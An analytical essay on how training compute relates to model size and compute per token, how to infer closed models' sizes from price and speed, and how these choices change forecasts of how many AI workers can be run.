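The table below covers four older models and eight newer ones. The developers of GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 3.1 405B published their token counts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) give the figures for DeepSeek's latest models, and *Kimi K2* (2025) gives those for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) gives the figures for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the token count for Olmo 3 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI. The last row is from *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). The calculations leave out reinforcement learning.

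| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | C (FLOP) | R | Actual size ÷ predicted size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 | 0.3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 | 0.78 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 | 1.4 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 20 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 39 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 400 | 0.22 |
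| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 8.2 | 36 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 4,400 | 0.07 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 480 | 0.20 |
| Olmo 3 7B (2025) | 7 | 6.1 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 870 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2,500 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 670 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 16 | 45 | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,800 | 0.08 |
| AliceAI 80B-A3B (2026) | 3 | 18.1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 6,000 | 0.06 |

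From DeepSeek-V3 onwards, every model has between 6 and 22 percent of the active parameters the rule predicts, so the uncorrected rule overestimates compute per token by a factor of 4.5 to 17. Sparsity explains only part of this gap, because Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B are dense and also fall far below the prediction. If the rule used 240 tokens per active parameter, the higher of the earlier estimates of the best ratio for sparse models, Kimi K2 would have 70 percent of the predicted active parameters, which is fairly close, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash would still have only 31 percent.

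PaLM and DeepSeek-V4-Flash took almost exactly the same training compute, so the rule predicts the same size for both, about 144 billion active parameters. PaLM has 540 billion and DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 13 billion, so PaLM needs about 42 times as much compute per token. GPT-3 and the AliceAI model are another such pair, with a 58-fold difference. In both pairs, the difference comes entirely from when and how developers built the models.

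The two newest DeepSeek models allow a comparison at roughly equal ability. In DeepSeek's own evaluations, the pretrained version of V4.1-Flash has knowledge, reasoning and coding abilities comparable to those of V4-Pro. V4.1-Flash took 2.2 times less compute to train than V4-Pro, and it needs 3.1 times less for each token it writes. It needs about six times less for each token in the prompt, because it uses only 8 billion parameters to read and 16 billion to write. The table uses 16 billion because training runs every token through all the layers. A single figure for FLOP per token can't represent a model like this well, since an agent that mostly reads new text needs about half the compute per token of one that mostly writes.

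Published parameter counts aren't fully comparable either. The count of 40 billion active parameters in *GLM-5* (2026) leaves out the output layer, which turns the model's final numbers into a probability for every possible token. Based on the listed dimensions, this layer has just under a billion parameters, so leaving it out understates compute per token by about 2 percent. The same omission matters more for small models. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of six models, it comes to 6.5 percent for the largest and 11 percent for the smallest.

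Token counts depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. According to *Motif 3* (2026), that model's 12.5 trillion training tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers its developers compared. Training compute is still 6ND with D at 12.5 trillion, because the chips processed that many tokens. But R looks at least a sixth lower than it would with any of those other tokenizers. None of these errors is large compared with the gaps in the table.

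### The slope, and why it is weak evidence

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of active parameters and training compute for all twelve models has a slope of 0.47. Its closeness to the 0.5 predicted by the square-root rule is mostly luck. Even if the twelve models were a random sample, the 95 percent interval would run from about −0.2 to 1.2. Leaving out the three models from before 2023 raises the slope to 0.84, and then leaving out Llama 3.1 405B as well lowers it to 0.65.

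The calculation is also biased towards a slope of 1, because N is a factor in C. If every developer trained on the same number of tokens, C would be proportional to N and the slope would be exactly 1, regardless of what ratio developers thought was best. The nine models since 2024 are fairly close to this case, because their sizes differ 135-fold but their token counts differ only about sevenfold.

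The models also differ in purpose. Some are the largest their developers could train, and others are deliberately small. Four of the twelve come from DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google, which made two of the older models, no longer publish these figures for their flagship models, so the table can't show whether the companies with the most compute follow the same pattern.

Successive models from one developer are a fairer test, though their exponents also vary. From DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro, training compute rose 3-fold and active parameters 1.3-fold, for an exponent of 0.26. From V4-Flash to V4.1-Flash, the exponent is 0.38. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash and V4-Pro at the same time on nearly the same amount of text, so the exponent between them had to be close to 1, and it is 0.98. Meta increased training compute from Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B without changing the model's size, so the exponent is zero.

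If a model's size is published but its token count is unknown, we can still check the rule over a plausible range of token counts. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion. Suppose Moonshot trained it on between 15.5 trillion tokens, the number it used for Kimi K2, and 45 trillion, the number DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash. Training compute would then be between 9.7 × 10²⁴ and 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and R would be between about 150 and 430. K3's size would be between 37 and 21 percent of the prediction, and the exponent from K2 to K3 would be between 1 and 0.53. For GLM-5.3, which has 40 billion active parameters according to *LARK* (2026), the same range of tokens gives 23 to 13 percent of the predicted size. Both models are probably much smaller than the uncorrected rule predicts, whatever their exact token counts.

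The released models therefore give good evidence about how much compute a model uses per token, but almost none about the exponent. Controlled experiments like Hoffmann's are still the better source for the exponent, even though they are much smaller.

### Reading a closed model's size from price and speed

Outsiders have to infer the size of a closed model. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) inferred the sizes of models that followed GPT-4, and he assumes GPT-4 itself had 1.8 trillion parameters. If sizes had kept growing as they did after GPT-3, frontier models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Erdil concluded that GPT-4o had around 200 billion total parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion.

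Erdil compared how fast companies served their models and what they charged. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 output tokens per second for each user and charged $10 per million. GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. He then used an internal Epoch AI model of inference costs to estimate how small GPT-4 would have to be to match GPT-4o's speed and price on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 an hour. He got about an eighth of its size, but thought this could easily be off by a factor of 2. Anthropic served Claude 3.5 Sonnet at only about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million, which suggested a larger model than GPT-4o.

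A model's speed is evidence of its size because chips must read the model's parameters from memory for every token they generate for a user. Eight chips that each read 4 terabytes per second can together read 32 terabytes per second. A dense model with 200 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 0.2 terabytes, so these chips can generate at most 160 tokens per second for each user.

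Other model sizes could produce the same speed. The model could have 400 billion parameters if the developer stores each one in 4 bits, or half a byte, or if it uses one byte each and spreads the model over 16 chips. For sparse models, the amount the chips read depends on the batch size, so the speed reflects a size between the active and total parameter counts. Many operators also use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast component drafts several tokens and the full model checks them all in one pass. This raises the speed without changing the size of the main model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has such a component.

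Price can be turned into an upper limit on active parameters:

active parameters ≤ price per token × useful FLOP per dollar ÷ 2

A chip that costs $3 an hour and does 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second delivers 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At $10 per million tokens, a model can have at most 600 billion active parameters. If half the price is margin, the limit falls to 300 billion. If small batches also cut the chip's useful speed to a tenth, it falls to 30 billion. The seller's margin and batch size are usually secret, so the estimate can be wrong by a factor of 10 or more.

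Kimi K3 is a good test of the method because its size is public. Its developer charges $15 per million output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. With the same assumptions about the chip, that price gives a limit of 900 billion active parameters, about nine times the true number. Anthropic charged the same price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Erdil guessed had 400 billion parameters. K3 has seven times that many in total and uses about a quarter that many on each token. This doesn't prove his guess wrong, because chips improved in between and he also based it on speed, but it does mean that two models with the same price can have very different sizes.

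Even within one model, prices aren't proportional to the number of operations. In K3, a fresh input token takes the same 2N FLOP as an output token, but input costs $3 per million tokens, a fifth of the output price. Chips can process input tokens in parallel but must generate output tokens one at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently.

Price is also a misleading measure of compute when comparing models. In *LARK*, several models wrote small programs for AI chips and proved them correct. GLM-5.3 used 466 million input tokens and cost $73 per proved program, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used 1,617 million and cost $39. Output was at most 2.4 percent of the input, so GLM-5.3 cost about 6.5 times as much per token. Yet it has only 2.5 times as many active parameters as the DeepSeek model uses to write, or 5 times as many as the DeepSeek model uses to read. Most of these tokens were cached,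 so the prices reflect storage as well as computation.

Number formats cause a further problem, because the 2N formula counts all operations equally. In its charts of compute per token, DeepSeek counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a third more active parameters than its predecessor V3.2, but with a million tokens in the context it needs only 27 percent as much compute per token, measured in 8-bit operations. New attention methods probably explain most of the reduction. The 4-bit expert parameters don't yet reduce arithmetic time, since existing chips multiply 4-bit by 8-bit numbers no faster than two 8-bit numbers. A worker forecast has to use the chip speed for the number format the model runs in. Using the 16-bit speed for a model that runs in a faster format underestimates the number of workers.

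*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall, rather than from prices. The method assumes that a model needs parameters to store facts, however well its developers train it. For four versions of Kimi K2 with a trillion parameters each, the estimates ranged from 0.7 to 1.4 trillion. That is accurate by the standards of this field, but the method estimates total parameters, and compute per token depends on active parameters. In the large sparse models discussed here, the active share ranges from about 3 to 6 percent, so converting total to active parameters adds another factor of 2 to the uncertainty.

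### The closed models since GPT-4

If GPT-4o had an eighth of GPT-4's parameters and took as much compute to train, OpenAI must have trained it on eight times as many tokens, assuming equal sparsity. R would then have risen 64-fold. Erdil attributed the drop in size mostly to changes that also raise R, such as heavy demand from users, and to distillation. He did not expect models to keep shrinking. He gave an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and about a 60 percent chance that frontier models would then grow less than 10-fold in size over three years.

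OpenAI next built a much larger model, GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. It cost 15 times as much as the original GPT-4o for input and 10 times as much for output, which Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, reads as a sign of its size. A comment on the forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* gives an estimate of 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5's pretraining, or 100 to 200 times the compute used for Kimi K2's. At 20 tokens per parameter, the rule then gives 1.6 to 2.2 trillion active parameters. Multiplying Erdil's estimate of 200 billion for GPT-4o by the price ratios gives 2 to 3 trillion total parameters. There is little reason to expect the two results to agree this closely, since one counts active parameters and the other total parameters, and every input is a guess.

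Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to keep up with earlier GPT releases, each of which had taken about 100 times as much as the one before. With that much compute, the rule predicts 2.9 trillion active parameters.

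Epoch AI attributes this to reinforcement learning and other post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. New methods for training reasoning models then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more training data than it had, at a time when Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. It worked on a smaller model instead. Epoch AI says OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheap to run, but isn't sure how much this mattered.

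Epoch AI notes that the training compute of the largest runs has been growing 5-fold a year, but that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 took less than 3 times its training compute. Over that period, 5-fold annual growth multiplies training compute by 56, for which the rule predicts a 7.5-fold rise in compute per token. For a 3-fold increase in training compute, it predicts only a 1.7-fold rise. Forecasters who applied the growth rate of the largest runs to the models people were using would therefore have overestimated the rise in compute per token by a factor of more than 4, even if the rule were exactly right.

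Epoch AI expects this gap to close. According to one estimate it cites, developers can increase post-training compute 10-fold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and any further increase would require a larger total training budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

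OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but as of October 2026 there seems to be no public estimate of training compute, for these or other closed frontier models from 2026, that could settle the matter. A new estimate would probably appear in Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*. To compile that list, researchers reviewed all recent releases from developers known to have enough chips. For lesser-known companies, they looked for models that scored at least as well on common tests as the weakest model already known to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. The list could therefore miss a large training run at a lesser-known company if it produced a poor model.

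## How far worker counts move

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days and then runs it on the same chips. The formulas in the previous sections give anywhere from about 160,000 to over 6 million AI workers, depending on which corrections the forecaster applies.

### One estimate, step by step

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips do 5.8 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP per second. If the model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, running it takes 4.1 × 10¹² FLOP per token. A worker that needs 10 tokens per second therefore uses 4.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the chips can run 1.4 million of them.

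If the developer instead trains on 400 tokens per parameter, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V3, the same training compute produces a model with 456 billion active parameters instead of 2 trillion, and the number of workers rises to 6.3 million. The run needs 183 trillion training tokens, just under the 200 trillion that *Slowdown After 2028* estimated to be usable. If the model also writes reasoning traces ten times as long for the same work, the number of workers falls to 630,000.

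These figures assume that chips do as much useful work per second in inference as in training. AI 2027 assumes that chips reach 40 percent of their rated speed in its growth projections, but that they reached only 10 percent when OpenAI served users in 2024. If training runs at 40 percent and inference at 10 percent, the same chips do a quarter as much useful work in inference as in training, which reduces the count to 160,000 workers.

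| Assumption added at each step | FLOP per token | Tokens per second per worker | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 training tokens per parameter | 4.1 × 10¹² | 10 | 1.4 million |
| 400 training tokens per parameter | 9.1 × 10¹¹ | 10 | 6.3 million |
| Reasoning traces ten times as long | 9.1 × 10¹¹ | 100 | 630,000 |
| Chips at 10 percent of rated speed instead of 40 | 9.1 × 10¹¹ | 100 | 160,000 |

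A forecaster who corrects only for overtraining gets 40 times as many workers as one who makes all three corrections. The last correction is the easiest to get wrong. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI puts inference at 5 to 30 percent of the chips' rated speed, but it uses their ratings for 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which are two to four times the 16-bit rating. If the training figure uses the 16-bit rating, the faster formats make up for some or all of the lost speed.

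The length of the input also matters. Epoch AI modelled how fast the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could run a model like Kimi K2.6, and calibrated the result on 111 real test runs. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input. AI workers that reread long files for every short answer therefore need far more chips to produce the same amount of output.

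### Tokens in training and tokens in use

There is a shorter way to get the first figure. Training takes three times as much compute per token as running the model, so the training chips can run the model on three times as many tokens per second as they trained it on:

tokens per second = 3D ÷ T

where D is the number of training tokens and T is the length of the run in seconds. The run in the example gets through 41 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 4.7 million per second, so afterwards the same chips can process 14 million per second. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, by Lukas Finnveden, derives the same formula.

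If developers run out of text and D stops growing, the number of workers on the training chips stops growing too, however much compute goes into the next model. Training for longer on the same chips reduces the number of workers they can run. A developer that trains for 200 days instead of 100 gets a model with √2 times as many parameters and can run 1 million workers instead of 1.4 million.

### Changing the exponent

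Suppose compute per token grows as C^a, where C is training compute and a is one half under the square-root rule. If training runs have a fixed length, the speed of the training chips grows in proportion to C, so the number of AI workers they can run grows as C^(1−a). When training compute rises 10,000-fold, the number of workers rises 100-fold if a = 0.5, 12-fold with the old exponent of 0.73, and 10,000-fold if compute per token stays flat. Each 0.1 added to the exponent a divides the growth in workers by about 2.5.

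If the workers run on a separate fleet of chips, their number is proportional to the size of the fleet divided by C^a. At the 5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reports for the largest training runs, training compute rises 10,000-fold in 5.7 years. Epoch AI finds that the world's inference capacity is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while AI 2027 projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year. The table shows how the number of workers would change over those 5.7 years.

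| Exponent a | On the training chips | On a fleet growing 3.4-fold a year | On a fleet growing 2.25-fold a year | On a fleet that does not grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000× | 1,100× | 104× | 1× |
| 0.4 | 251× | 28× | 2.6× | 0.025× |
| 0.5 | 100× | 11× | 1.0× | 0.01× |
| 0.6 | 40× | 4.4× | 0.41× | 0.004× |
| 0.73 | 12× | 1.3× | 0.12× | 0.0012× |
| 1 | 1× | 0.11× | 0.010× | 0.0001× |

Changing the exponent by 0.1 has the same proportional effect in every column, but the fleet's growth rate determines whether the number of workers rises or falls. The number stays constant when the fleet grows by a factor of 5^a per year. Under the square-root rule, that factor is 2.24, almost exactly the rate in AI 2027.

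Training compute can't grow faster than the world's fleet of AI chips forever. AI 2027 projected a fleet equivalent to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. At 40 percent of rated speed, the example run would take up about 0.8 percent of them. After a 10,000-fold rise in training compute, a run of the same length would take up about 7 percent of the fleet if the fleet grew 3.4-fold a year, but about three quarters if it grew 2.25-fold a year. In the slower case, training compute could soon grow no faster than the fleet.

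*Counting AGIs* includes forecasts for 2030 at both extremes. One method assumes that compute per token is a fixed fraction of training compute (a = 1). Using GPT-3's ratio, it gives 7,814 AGIs, each running at about 13 tokens per second. Another method holds compute per token constant (a = 0) and gives 6.1 billion AGIs at the same speed. The exponent accounts for a factor of about 9,000 in this 780,000-fold difference. The rest comes from different starting points, since the second method begins with an estimate of how many tokens OpenAI was already serving.

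A fixed ratio would emerge if developers ran out of text and put all further training compute into parameters. The essay nonetheless calls the fixed-ratio method its least justifiable, on the grounds that it is hard to imagine a future in which such a ratio would emerge. The second method would give about 64 million AGIs if compute per token followed the square-root rule instead of staying flat.

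### Which chips to count

Assuming that AI workers run only on the training chips can leave out most of the chips available. If all 18 million H100-equivalents ran the 2-trillion-parameter model from the example, they could support about 180 million workers at 10 tokens per second each, compared with 1.4 million on the training chips.

*Counting AGIs* bases its count on the training chips, arguing that rival companies would be competing for any others and that a government project might refuse to run its model on outside hardware. A commenter on the essay replies that a company able to turn computing time into skilled labour could outbid other customers for cloud chips. If two companies had such models, they might bid against each other, but the chips would run AGIs whichever one won. The commenter accepts the narrower count for a project that keeps its model on its own hardware, but expects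 this to last only a few months.

The bidding argument is persuasive for a forecast covering several years, but buying or renting chips takes time, so the training chips are still a sensible starting point for the first weeks. A forecaster can also use data on how a developer divides its compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference.

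### Comparing published counts

Published worker counts are hard to compare because they are based on different amounts of work per AI. The table below converts each count to total tokens per second, then to a number of workers at 10 tokens per second each. *Counting AGIs* is the source for Davidson's and Aschenbrenner's counts and for Aschenbrenner's benchmark of 100 tokens a minute.

| Estimate | Published count | Tokens per second for each | Total tokens per second | Workers at 10 tokens per second |
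|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 on its training chips | 300,000 | 10 | 3 million | 300,000 |
| The example above, R = 20 | 1.4 million | 10 | 14 million | 1.4 million |
| Finnveden, a quarter of the world's chips in 2023 | 500,000 | 50 | 23 million | 2.3 million |
| AI 2027, one company in early 2027 | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million | 6.9 million |
| Aschenbrenner, AGI on future inference chips | 100 million | 1.7 | 170 million | 17 million |
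| Epoch AI, OpenAI in 2025 | 7 million | 31 | 220 million | 22 million |

The published counts differ by a factor of more than 300, and the adjusted counts by a factor of about 70. Adjusting them also changes their order. Aschenbrenner's count is 14 times Epoch AI's but implies slightly fewer tokens, so the gap comes entirely from different assumptions about how many tokens a worker needs.

Epoch AI's figure of 31 tokens per second is an average over 24 hours and combines two methods. One matches tokens to the speed of human thought, which would give 80 million workers. The other uses software tasks that take a person an hour and GPT-5 between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI also compares its result with a third method, which divides OpenAI's daily compute by that of a human brain and gives about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI calls this 500 times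 smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only 70 times as large.

Epoch AI also assumes that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, much less than the 4.1 trillion in the example. OpenAI had about twice as much useful inference compute as the example, but Epoch AI allows three times as many tokens per worker and lowers its total to reflect actual usage. Together, these differences explain why Epoch AI counts five times as many workers as the example.

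Finnveden's count is a lower bound on how much human-level AI the world could run. He assumed that the world's AI chips could do 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s and that a quarter of them would run human-level AI if it existed. A model trained for a year on that quarter would have about 11 trillion parameters, and the same chips could run it at 23 million tokens per second. A smaller model would take less compute per token, and a larger one would need more chips to train, so either would allow more tokens per second. The bound rises with the square root of the number of chips. According to a later comment on *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, the post's exact numbers depend on the architectures and scaling laws of the time.

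Finnveden cites Jacob Steinhardt's estimate that a single copy of Chinchilla could run at 1,400 tokens per second, which Steinhardt says could be off by up to a factor of 10. Google's larger PaLM model had been measured at about 34 tokens per second. A total of 23 million tokens per second would support about 16,000 copies at Steinhardt's speed, or about 680,000 at PaLM's. The total amount of text would be the same, so a count of copies means little unless the speed of each copy is also given.

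AI 2027 calculates its count from memory bandwidth alone, and the result is too high for early 2027. It gives the model roughly 10 trillion active parameters, so generating 69 million tokens per second would take 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The 400,000 H100-equivalents it assigns to the job can do about 4 × 10²⁰ in 16-bit arithmetic. In 4-bit arithmetic they would have to run at 87 percent of their maximum speed, but Epoch AI found about 65 percent in real tests where arithmetic was the bottleneck. The problem disappears by the end of 2027 because AI 2027 projects that the model will shrink to 2 trillion parameters. Its figures for that date are also inconsistent. The detailed table has 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, while the summary has about a million at 500 words per second, which is 2.6 times as many tokens in total.

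Even after converting everything to tokens, we still need to know how much work gets done per token. A comment on Finnveden's essay reports that a leading coding agent used a median of 2.6 million tokens per software bug fixed. If the example's chips ran that agent at 14 million tokens per second, they would produce about five fixes per second, which is a more concrete forecast than 1.4 million workers.

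### When a shortage of compute holds automation back

Under the square-root rule, developers with smaller training runs can run fewer AI workers. Their models are smaller and need less compute per worker, but they also have fewer chips, and the second effect is larger. With 100-day training runs, 20 training tokens per parameter and 10 tokens per second per worker, a developer needs a training run of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to have enough chips for a million workers, and 2.5 × 10³² FLOP for a billion. If each worker uses 100 tokens per second, both thresholds are 100 times higher.

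Davidson similarly concluded from his takeoff model that the compute needed to run AI holds automation back if training requirements are low, but rarely does if they are near 10³⁶ FLOP. In the example, a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP leaves enough chips for 35 million workers, too few to replace everyone who does cognitive work, while a run of 10³⁶ FLOP leaves enough for 63 billion.

The second figure assumes that all 10³⁶ FLOP are physical operations, but Davidson estimated that requirement for the algorithms of the early 2020s. If algorithms became 10,000 times as efficient, training would take 10³² physical FLOP, and the square-root rule would give about 630 million workers. Davidson's default figures give over a trillion, so his conclusion that a shortage is rare near 10³⁶ depends heavily on his assumption that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run a model as much as the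 compute needed to train it.

Price is unlikely to limit the number of AI workers. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* notes that in 2023 a chip doing about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s rented for $1 an hour. At that rate, each worker in the example would cost about 40 cents an hour. Even one that used 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a common estimate for the human brain, would cost $10 an hour. But if AI added trillions of dollars to the economy, demand could push chip prices up, and the supply of chips would then limit how many AIs could run.

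The number of AI workers needed also rises as automation proceeds. When AI automates writing emails, for example, people move to other work, such as coding. To automate coding next, AI has to match the output of more people than were coding at the start. A forecaster who compares the AI workforce with today's employment in an occupation will therefore predict automation too early.

For AI research alone, the thresholds are much lower. The example's chips process 14 million tokens per second, or 1,400 for each of the roughly 10,000 people at leading AI companies. AI would therefore match those people's total output when each token was worth 1/1,400 of a second of a researcher's time. Finnveden concludes that AI could contribute more to research than people do while each system's thinking was still well below human level. He notes that this argument fails if a large amount of mediocre work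 can't replace good work.

### What a surplus is worth

A developer with more compute than its AI workers need can use the surplus to make them more capable, for example by letting each one think longer or make more attempts. Automation can therefore happen earlier, because a model with less training can reach the required performance by using more inference compute.

Suppose that when a model first becomes good enough to automate the work, the world has 100 times the inference compute needed to do so. A year earlier, the largest training run would have been 5 times smaller and the world's inference compute 3.4 times smaller. If 1 percent more inference compute makes up for 1 percent less training compute, as Epoch AI assumes, each year earlier divides the surplus by 17 (5 × 3.4). A 100-fold surplus would then bring automation forward by about 1.6 years.

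By the same calculation, a tenfold error in the number of workers moves the date by about 10 months. A 2.5-fold error, equivalent to an error of 0.1 in the exponent over four orders of magnitude, moves it by about 4 months. These figures are rough, but they show that the worker count can affect a forecast even when there are more than enough workers.

Davidson's model leaves this trade switched off by default. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a detailed review of the model, gives this default its highest severity rating, because the results are very sensitive to the trade and companies have good reason to make it. Davidson wrote that the trade would significantly shorten timelines if training took 10³⁶ FLOP and running the AI took little compute. He also noted that the first AI workforce produced this way might be smaller than the human workforce, because each AI worker would need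 so much compute to run.

Davidson wrote that the evidence supports the trade over at least a few orders of magnitude, while the theory seems to allow it almost indefinitely. The reviewer's theoretical model allows no more than about three orders of magnitude, so the reviewer saw no conflict between theory and evidence. The 1.6-year example needs only about one order of magnitude.

The same trade implies that output grows faster than the number of chips. In Epoch AI's analysis, output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute, T is training compute and c is around 1. Doubling the chips doubles both I and T, which roughly quadruples output. This formula gives the amount of a given kind of work done, whereas the square-root rule gives the number of copies of ever larger models. A larger model can use more compute per token but less in total if it needs fewer tokens or attempts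 to finish the work. Epoch AI expects these gains to stop once more training no longer improves performance on the task.

### What limits the value of extra workers

Even unlimited AI workers wouldn't produce unlimited output. In Davidson's model, if cognitive labour grows without limit while physical capital and technology stay fixed, GDP rises only about fourfold. An unlimited number of architects can't put up buildings without cranes and concrete. A simple formula with the same limit is

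Y = (0.5 × K^(−0.5) + 0.5 × L^(−0.5))^(−2)

where Y is output, K is physical capital and L is cognitive labour, all equal to 1 at the start. If L rises to 10 with K fixed, Y rises to 2.3. It reaches 3.3 when L is 100 and 3.8 when L is 1,000. Near the limit, a forecaster who is wrong about the number of workers by a factor of 10 is wrong about output by only 14 percent.

Tasks can limit one another in the same way. If the formula describes two equal halves of all cognitive work, and unlimited AI workers take over one half, people can move to the other half and do twice as much of it, but total output still rises only eightfold. After that, another million AI workers on the automated half add almost nothing. Output rises further only when AI learns more of the remaining tasks, which depends on training, or when people get better at them.

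AI research is also limited by the compute researchers need to test their ideas. AI 2027 forecasts that in late 2027 the leading company will use only 6 percent of its compute to run AI researchers and 35 percent for their experiments, because researchers would already be plentiful and experiments would be the bottleneck. Many researchers working at once also duplicate one another's work. A heavier penalty for this duplication in Davidson's model can move the most likely date of full automation from 2040 to 2045.

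These limits hold for fixed technology and capital. AI workers who improve chips, algorithms or factories raise the limits, so an error in estimating their number has more lasting effects than an error in estimating the number of workers who answer customers' questions.

### Davidson's sensitivity analysis

When Davidson samples all his model's inputs together, the time from 20 percent to 100 percent automation has a median of 2.9 years and an 80 percent range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. His parameter importance analysis changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their default values. The reviewer thinks the most important inputs are the compute needed to train AGI and the FLOP gap, which is how many times more training compute AGI needs than AI that can do only the easiest valuable work.

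Testing sensitivity only at the default training requirement can easily understate how much the compute needed to run AI matters. At the default of 10³⁶ FLOP, the model projects more AI workers than are needed, so doubling the compute for each one changes little, but at 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP the same doubling could delay full automation. A test done at the default is therefore unreliable for a forecaster who expects AGI from a small training run.

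The reviewer asked for one test that averages each input's effect over the plausible values of the others, and another that changes inputs in pairs. For worker counts, the most useful pair would be training compute and running compute, with the tradeoff between them enabled.

Another of the reviewer's objections could make a shortage of workers more likely. Davidson multiplies hardware by software to get effective compute, but better architectures may help more at larger scales. The review compares LSTMs with the transformers that replaced them, and their scaling laws imply that the transformers' advantage would grow about 150-fold between training runs of 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP. If future improvements behave the same way, AGI would take less physical compute to train and would arrive sooner. But under the square-root rule, a training run 150 times smaller would leave chips for only about a twelfth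 as many workers when AGI first arrives.

The reviewer also questions how the model handles delays in deploying AI. Davidson represents them with a smaller FLOP gap, which shortens takeoff. A company with enough compute for a million AI workers may still need months to reorganise its work around them. The reviewer argues that growth can't keep accelerating without limit unless these delays shrink towards zero, and that the model should either include them explicitly or explain why they would shrink.
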